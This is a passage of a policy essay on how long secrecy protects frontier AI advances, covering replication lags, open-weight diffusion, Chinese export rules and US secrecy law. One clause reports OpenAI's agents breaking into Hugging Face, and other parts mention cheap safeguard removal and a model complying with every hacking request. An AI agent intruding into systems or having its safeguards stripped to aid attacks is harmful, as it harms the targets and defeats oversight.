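These counts differ widely for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it until December 2021, so the lag from paper to paper was 19 months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier required a copy to have the same architecture, to start training from random weights, and to score within 2 per cent of the original.

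Most of the necessary knowledge was public, so secrecy explains little of this delay. Cottier found that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train models of that size. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed runs and experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later, using better chips and free software. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

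Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they had not done so sooner because they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably such models improve with size. They learned both from OpenAI's paper. Publicity about GPT-3 did more to speed up other developers than any free software or donated computing.

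Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had published nothing. His best guess was that within six months another developer would have either built a model as good as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it, the rules for predicting how a model improves with more computing. His 90 per cent range was one to eighteen months. This is one researcher's judgement and the range is wide, but it is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of how long full secrecy would have protected a major AI result.

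### Scores since GPT-4

For later models there is a better yardstick than a case-by-case comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index treats a model's expected score on each benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

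expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the marks. C, D and a are fitted to all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

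The table shows how many days after each leading model's release another company released a model that scored at least as high, and how many days after it a Chinese developer did. The scores come from the edition of the index that runs to early August 2026.

| Leading model | Released | First match by another company | Days | First Chinese match | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | Qwen2.5-72B | 555 |
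| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 220 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 | Qwen3.7-Max | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | None by 2 August | Over 150 |
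| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | None by 2 August | Over 101 |

No single row is very reliable. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a width of about six points. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress, which is longer than most of the lags between American companies. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

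Scores also change when the index adds benchmarks. In the edition above, Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro, so the match came only with Opus 4.7, after 126 days. In an edition from a few weeks earlier, Opus 4.6 was 0.8 points ahead, which made the lag 56 days. The order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro also differs between the two editions.

The evidence for the general pattern is firmer. From o1 onwards, another company typically needed about three months to match the leader, and Chinese developers needed six to eight months when they managed it at all. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a shorter average lag for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, but the average gap it reports, 8 points, is about seven months of progress at the recent pace. These lags are all far shorter than the four years the Soviet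 Union needed to match the first American atomic test.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after GPT-4 had held first place for a median of only seven weeks, partly because companies overtake their own models. GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook it. On the later scores, OpenAI then held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models. Anthropic matched the first of them in April but still trailed, because OpenAI had since released a higher-scoring model.

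### Eight days in November

The most recent exchange at the frontier was much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2 set a record of 74.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra scores 9 points higher than the old one. If both companies ran the test in the same way, that would be about 77 per cent, and the record would have lasted eight days.

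OpenAI had no lead to match on another test, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks with several steps. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so by these figures the older GPT-6 Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2 when Fable came out. The scores are not quite comparable, since Fable's covers 113 tasks and Astra's covers 122, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

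Nobody can copy a frontier model in eight days, so OpenAI must have been developing GPT-6.2 for months, and would presumably have released something similar even if Anthropic had released nothing. Short intervals like this show that two companies were close all along, but they are no evidence of how fast one could reproduce a technique that only the other knew. The o1 case is more useful for that question.

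### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It withheld the training algorithm, the problems and its scoring method, and it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

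Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, but not how OpenAI had done it. Many outside researchers guessed that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or had the model search a tree of possible next steps.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview came out. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, after 130 days, along with the weights and a paper explaining the method. The recipe turned out to be fairly simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates how much better than the rest of the group each answer was:

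Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in four is right, it gets an A of about +1.73 and the three wrong ones get about −0.58 each. In DeepSeek's first trial, which used no human examples of reasoning, the model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The paper also reported that marking each step and searching a tree had not worked for DeepSeek. Outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using these two approaches, so other developers could now avoid the expense of trying them.

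How long OpenAI's secrecy lasted depends on which version of its work a rival had to match. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's R1 at 139.7, above the 135.8 of o1-preview, which was four months old when R1 came out. The full o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7, and no Chinese model in the index matched it until July 2025. The lag is longer still if counted from OpenAI's internal work. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff were excited about a project called Q*, which led to o1, and DeepSeek released R1 fourteen months after that report.

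Secrecy caused only part of these delays. R1 needed a strong ordinary model as its base, and DeepSeek released that model, V3, only on 26 December. DeepSeek would not have finished V3 any sooner if it had known OpenAI's recipe in September. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which would have shortened the lag. Moonshot described a similar training method in the same week as DeepSeek, so more than one team was evidently able to develop the idea.

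The publication revealed to everyone else what was still secret. OpenAI could keep its own staff quiet, but it couldn't stop a competitor from publishing, just as Szilard couldn't stop Joliot in 1939.

### Catching up with fewer chips

Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, which probably explains much of their longer lag. A simple model shows how the shortage and the lag are connected. Suppose a leader reaches some result using an amount of computing C, and a rival can afford only a fraction f of that. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result by a factor of g every year. After t years the result needs C/gᵗ, and the rival can reach it once this has fallen to fC. Solving C/gᵗ = fC for t gives

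t = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed halves every eight months, which makes g about 3. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computing after seven years, a factor of only 1.7 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor for language models was about 4.

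The index allows a rough check, because Epoch AI also estimates the computing used to train many models. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 with a seventh of the computing, 451 days later. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5, also with about a seventh of the computing, after 260 days. The formula then gives a g of about 5 for the first pair and about 15 for the second.

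Fifteen is probably too high. The figure for GPT-5's computing is speculative, and both pairs are cases where a rival succeeded, while developers who tried the same with little computing and failed do not appear. The later models could also learn from the answers of earlier ones, which saves computing without any better algorithm. Even so, the plausible range is wide, and it makes a large difference to the lag:

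| Rival's share of the leader's computing | g = 1.7 | g = 3 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.25 years |
| One tenth | 4.3 years | 2.1 years | 0.83 years |
| One hundredth | 8.7 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |

The formula assumes the rival's budget stays the same. If the rival doubles its computing every year, g becomes 2g, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing needs 1.3 years instead of 2.1 when g is 3. The formula also leaves out tacit knowledge. A rival with the chips and the algorithms may still spend months learning to run them.

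A rival that matches the leader's old result can still be behind, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023. Better algorithms give more developers access to a given ability, but they also let the leader do more with the chips it already has. If both use the same algorithms and the leader keeps its advantage in chips, the rival will keep reaching each result t years late. A project trying to keep others from gaining one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, can delay them by only t years. A project that just wants to stay ahead of a foreign government can do so for as long as it has more chips.

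### What secrecy would add

All this assumes that the rival learns about better algorithms as soon as the leader does. A state project would try to prevent that, and the effect of its secrecy depends on whether rivals eventually find the same techniques.

Suppose first that they find each technique for themselves d years after the leader. At any moment they are then using methods that are d years old, and the lag becomes

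t = d + ln(1/f) / ln(g).

If d is six months and g is 3, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing waits 2.6 years instead of 2.1. For a rival with as much computing as the leader, the lag goes from nothing to six months. Secrecy about algorithms therefore lengthens the lag proportionally most for well-equipped rivals, while a shortage of chips accounts for most of the lag for the others. Secrecy also matters more if algorithms improve quickly. If g is 16, the same six months lengthen the smaller rival's lag from ten months to sixteen.

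Rivals would take longer to catch up if they never found some of the techniques. If those techniques account for a share s of all progress, measured in logarithms because yearly gains multiply, rivals improve by a factor of g^(1 − s) a year and their lag grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Permanently hiding a third of all progress would raise the smaller rival's lag from 2.1 years to 3.1.

Nobody has measured s. A single American company probably accounts for a small share, since its competitors at home and abroad also invent things, but a state project that absorbed all the leading American companies would account for a much larger one. However, techniques that several teams can reach within months, like R1's, belong in the first calculation, and they seem to be more common than techniques that nobody else ever finds. The leading American companies have also withheld most of their training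 methods since 2023, and rivals still matched o1 and GPT-5 in just over three months. A state project would gain only from the secrecy it added to what these companies already maintain.

That addition could still be substantial, because today's closed companies hide their methods but advertise their results. A rival can learn from a product launch that something is possible, measure how good the product is, train on its answers and hire the people who built it. All the lags in the table come from years when rivals could do these things, so they may well understate how long rivals would take to match a project that released nothing and kept its staff. The best reason to think so is Cottier's account of Google and DeepMind, which lacked only the conviction that GPT-3 was worth building.

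The same evidence suggests that secrecy now brings less of this benefit. In 2020 a competent laboratory could doubt that a bigger language model was worth the money. Now the leading developers all expect more computing and more reinforcement learning to bring better results, and they are spending accordingly whether or not a rival announces anything. Secrecy would therefore hide less from them than it would have from DeepMind in 2020. It would matter most for a result nobody else was looking for, but a project would have to recognise such a result before telling anyone.

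## Whether open-weight models make secrecy pointless

A rival does not have to match a frontier result itself if some other company does so and puts the weights online. Critics of AI controls often conclude that governments gain little by restricting the best models. In R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the free-market think tank asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to get it some other way. A contributor to Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time, but thinks they are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread innovation around the world. Applied to a state project, the argument has these steps:

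- Anyone can download the weights of very capable models.
- Nobody can recall them.
- These models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.
- A state project therefore gains nothing by keeping its own models secret.

The premises are nearly true, but the conclusion follows only if a few months don't matter. The argument also assumes that companies will keep publishing weights this good. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, where continued publication became doubtful in the autumn of 2026.

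### How good the public models are

Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). One leaderboard is weak evidence of general ability. On Epoch AI's index, K3 had only caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

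Running such a model is harder than downloading it. At one byte per weight, K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, so it needs at least 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but they are less capable.

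A published model soon becomes impossible to recall. K3 takes just over six hours to download at one gigabit a second, so copies can be in dozens of countries by the next day. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish. But the copies do not improve by themselves. If every developer stopped releasing weights today, a lag of four months would grow to about sixteen months within a year, less whatever people gained by training the old models further. The case against secrecy therefore depends on developers continuing to release new models.

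Estimates of the lag depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI put the average for open-weight models at three months in data up to October 2025, and Edwards and Emberson put it at four months for the period since January 2026. Comparisons of Chinese with American models give longer lags. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, and Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited an Epoch AI average of seven months since 2023. The two sets of estimates cover different models, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

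The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked only at cyber skills, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two tests AISI used. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding a way into a website or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

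AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it used few scenarios, and because a model may fail either from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. AISI did not tune the models for the tests, so the open ones may be slightly better than they looked, but a real network would probably have people defending it, which would make an attack harder. The cyber figures are not a reliable guide to other abilities, because an open model could be much further behind in biology, or no further behind at all.

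Open-weight developers, like other rivals, might also fall further behind a sealed state project, because they could not train on its answers.

An episode in June 2026 suggests how open models weaken a restriction. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. A writer in Lawfare considers the release a deliberate response. Z.ai may well have chosen the date for effect, but it must have done most of the work long before. Anthropic's customers could switch to the free model at once, though on AISI's tests it performed only about as well as the models Anthropic had sold them several months earlier. The government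 later lifted the directive.

### What weights reveal

Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training code and data that fully open-source models include, as the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* explains.

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers, and the sizes of the tables reveal the model's design. One table has a row for each token in the model's vocabulary. Other tables show how many layers the model has and how many experts each layer contains. An engineer can copy this layout for a new model.

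Anyone who downloads the file also has a working system. They can inspect its internal values as it answers, see the probability of every possible next token, and train it further on their own data. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The weights do not show how the developer made them. A model will sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, but nobody can recover a list of sources from the weights, or the rules the developer used to discard data. The weights also contain no record of failed attempts. If a developer tried thirty ways of teaching its model to reason before one worked, its rivals get the model that worked but may still have to repeat many of the failures when they build a larger one.

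Suppose the United States had given other countries finished bombs in 1946 but no plutonium plants. Those countries could have used the bombs, or taken them apart to study the design, but they would still have had to learn how to make plutonium. A developer with someone else's open weights is in a similar position. It can copy the model as often as it likes, but it still has to learn how to train one.

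Public weights therefore threaten some secrets much more than others. A project that wants to keep criminals from getting an AI that finds flaws in software has failed once an open-weight model can do this well. But if the project's secret is a cheaper way to train models, rivals still have to discover it after Moonshot or Meta publishes a model made by other means, unless a developer also publishes a paper explaining the technique, as DeepSeek did with R1.

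### Time for defenders

If the public models are four or five months behind, people who must defend themselves against a new ability have that long to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". By this reasoning, a delay can be useful even if the ability is bound to spread eventually.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has been the best test of the idea so far. The R Street Institute says the model found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, and FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic kept the model out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

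Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In July Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the code-security company Semgrep, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 was good at detecting one common kind of flaw. But he said no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack.

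That was out of date by September. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an unnamed American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The buffer had lasted about five months. The committee concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is not much shorter than six, and how much the defenders had repaired by then matters more.

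A browser maker can send most of its users a fix within days, but a hospital may keep using hard-to-update equipment for years, so five months would be far too short. Releasing a fix can also shorten the buffer, because an attacker can often find the repaired flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and then attack everyone who has not yet updated.

Attackers can also do a lot of harm with models well below the frontier. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had performed far worse than Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's network test. If the attacker used a model of similar ability to V4-Pro, keeping frontier models secret would not have protected the banks.

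Safeguards do little to slow such people down. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. One DeepSeek model, with no safeguards removed, complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports this result in a commentary (CNAS (2026) for short).

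Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services. The services' safety controls blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Ondrejka (2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). Ondrejka's company sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the access rules he argues for.

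The episode still points to a difficulty for a state project. Defenders gain nothing from a secret model they cannot use. To use the buffer, the project would have to let software makers, banks and network operators test their systems with its model, and the model could leak from any of them.

### Whether China will go on publishing

Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are short of chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that developers around the world then improve the models, which partly offsets the effect of American export controls. But free models earn little. 80,000 Hours puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether their business strategies will work in the long term.

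The Chinese government has encouraged open releases while preparing to limit them. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3 came out, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source." Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

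The draft rules of 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. The table draws on ChinaTalk's analysis of the three thresholds for leading models. A model that met any one of them would need a licence.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses large models that use only a few of their weights for each token |
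| Two trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A developer can make its model slightly smaller |
| Global top ten on some measure | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking body | Rankings disagree, and a narrow measure is enough |

The threshold for size is likely to catch Chinese models long before the one for computing does. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion work on each token. By the rule of thumb for training, it would reach the computing threshold only after

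10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens,

about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The top-ten test could apply to almost anything. Its measures include training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives worldwide, so a cheap and popular model might qualify without being especially capable.

According to the ministry, the draft exempts anything already public and services that people reach through a website, an app or a programming interface. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that a ministry spokesperson promised open-source technologies would be cleared immediately once the developer files an application. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the rules will give Beijing little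 more than a list of releases, but if officials can refuse, they will be able to stop a release before anyone has a copy, while the weights can still be controlled.

One part took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such an interim system. A company must register if it sells the technology abroad, licenses it to foreigners or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The form also covers exports without a contract, which may be meant to include open releases. For now, developers have to judge for themselves whether putting weights online is an export.

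The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a proposal, but some companies had already changed what they released. Alibaba had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, although Qwen models have been among the most downloaded in the world. It may have been anticipating the rules, or it may have wanted to charge for its best model, as Meta does. Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent had done the same with Hy4.

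CNAS introduced its October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by describing the draft as a sign that Beijing may be shifting away from its longtime embrace of open-weight models. Fear of dissidents is unlikely to be the reason. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* argues that officials feel confident of their control over the domestic internet, where users have to prove their identity at several points. Cyberattacks seem a likelier reason. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of its models as strategic assets. If he is right, China may restrict the models that are best at hacking and keep giving away models for other work.

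Companies outside China also release open weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before the Chinese announcement, and in March 2026 Nvidia brought Mistral, Perplexity and other companies together to develop open frontier models. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has a commercial reason to support their release. If China pulled back, the supply of open models would probably shrink but not end.

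Fewer public releases would make American secrecy more effective against criminals and small states, but hardly more effective against China. Chinese developers would still have their own models, as Alibaba still has the weights it withheld.

### American companies on Chinese weights

The House committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months finding out why American companies use Chinese models, and published their findings on 20 November 2026. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses they found.

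The two chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to deal with than radios on a tower, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

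Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the committees' figures on American use of these models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share may be too low, because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, or too high, because OpenRouter's users are looking for alternatives and many businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies still dominate business buying, according to *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

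Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself. He also finds their account of the risks vague, since any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted, which seems a sensible rule for American models as well. Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its new owner, SpaceX, also has its own Grok models to promote.

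The committees want an American alternative. Mint reports that they propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The government would in effect arrange for American developers to distil the same models that it wants to stop Chinese developers from distilling. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes that leading developers release capable open weights on a schedule, after independent risk tests, and in return be able to cooperate against theft without breaking antitrust law.

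Neither plan fits easily with a secret state project. A project that absorbed the leading companies and released nothing would not share its models' answers with other developers or publish older models. American businesses that want weights they can run and adapt would then have one more reason to use Chinese ones.

### Weights already released

Most government action against Chinese models so far has targeted services. Italy's regulator stopped DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred its app from official devices. These measures do not affect models that people run on their own hardware. As the Atlantic Council points out, the app sends what users type to servers in China, while a model running on the user's own hardware sends no data elsewhere.

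A government can decide which AI models its own offices use. An order that became public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from the systems of US federal civilian agencies. According to Yeni Şafak, the House chairmen want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to federal contractors, and to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government could also order hosting sites on its territory to delete a model and cloud companies to refuse to run it.

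If the US government ordered Hugging Face to delete GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai made public in August 2026, the order would mostly affect people who obey the law, including security teams like Hugging Face's own. A cautious bank would stop using the model, and a start-up without a copy would have to find a foreign site. Someone who had already stripped the safeguards and renamed the file would be unaffected.

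Both governments have more or less accepted this. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones, and that the next administration began to withdraw the rule that May. The Chinese draft contains a similar exemption. In the United States, a ban on passing on published weights might also violate the First Amendment.

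A government has far more influence before a release than after it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer could publish only as much as a rigorous risk assessment supported. After a release, hardware is the main thing left to control. A criminal group that wants to run K3 has to buy or rent at least 20 expensive chips, and a government can watch who does that. But Meta's Muse Glimmer takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so a good laptop can already run it, and a government cannot watch everyone with a laptop.

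## Whether US law could make AI research secret

No American law makes AI research secret as such. The government can classify work it pays for, enforce secrecy agreements, keep inventions out of the patent record and require licences for exports. It would probably need a new statute to stop a private company from publishing its own training method, and a court might well strike that statute down.

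### What existing law covers

The main presidential order on classification, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that somebody produces for it. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Officials could therefore classify the results of a government project, whether civil servants or contractors obtained them, but not a method that Google discovered with its own money.

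The government can also impose secrecy by contract. A company that joined a state project would have to accept its security rules, and its staff would sign secrecy agreements to get their clearances. American courts enforce such agreements strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let it take all his profits because he had broken his agreement. A researcher who joined a state project could therefore need permission to publish for life, but the agreements wouldn't bind researchers who never signed them.

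The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to people who never agreed to keep anything secret. If a defence agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. The inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand of these orders are in force. However, the agencies find out about inventions only from patent applications, and AI companies have little reason to file them for their best training methods, which they mostly protect as trade secrets.

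Export controls are the broadest of the existing tools. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to release it to a foreign national inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". It could use this power to keep a technique from a company's foreign researchers, but not from their American colleagues. The rules also exempt most technology that is already published, so a company that needed a licence to explain a method to a Chinese engineer could usually post the method online without a licence.

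### The fight over codes

The closest precedent is cryptography. Like AI, it is mathematics with both military and commercial uses. In the 1970s, academics began to publish on the subject, which intelligence agencies had regarded as their own.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had tried to patent. If he described it to anyone, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The same spring, a group of inventors in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had avoided the problem by circulating their encryption method before they applied for a patent, so a secrecy order would have protected little.

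The House Committee on Government Operations examined these disputes in 1980, in the same report that traced the born-secret doctrine. In a May 1978 memorandum, Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the arms export rules, which then covered cryptography, were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The State Department kept the licensing system anyway.

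The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics, convened with the agency's encouragement, proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's comments. The arrangement resembled Gregory Breit's committee of 1940, except that journal editors cooperated with Breit.

In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control. The directive is of limited help to AI companies because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and contrasts it with proprietary research. Google's transformer paper fits the definition, but the training recipe that OpenAI withheld for o1 does not. Any president could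 also replace the directive without asking Congress.

The best-known court case began with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as a munition that needed an export licence. Mark and Scher quote his complaint that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to publish it in journals and online discussion groups. He sued in 1995, and a federal court in California ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. It then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

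In 1994 the State Department let anyone export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but refused an export licence for a disk containing the same programs. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later shipped its source code to Europe as printed books and scanned the pages.

Cryptographers won most of these disputes in practice, but never got a binding ruling that the government may not control their ideas. While the controls lasted, they led American companies to sell weakened encryption abroad for years. A government that restricted AI methods in the same way might eventually back down too, but about five years of litigation is a long time compared with how long any secret in AI lasts.

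### Algorithms, weights and free speech

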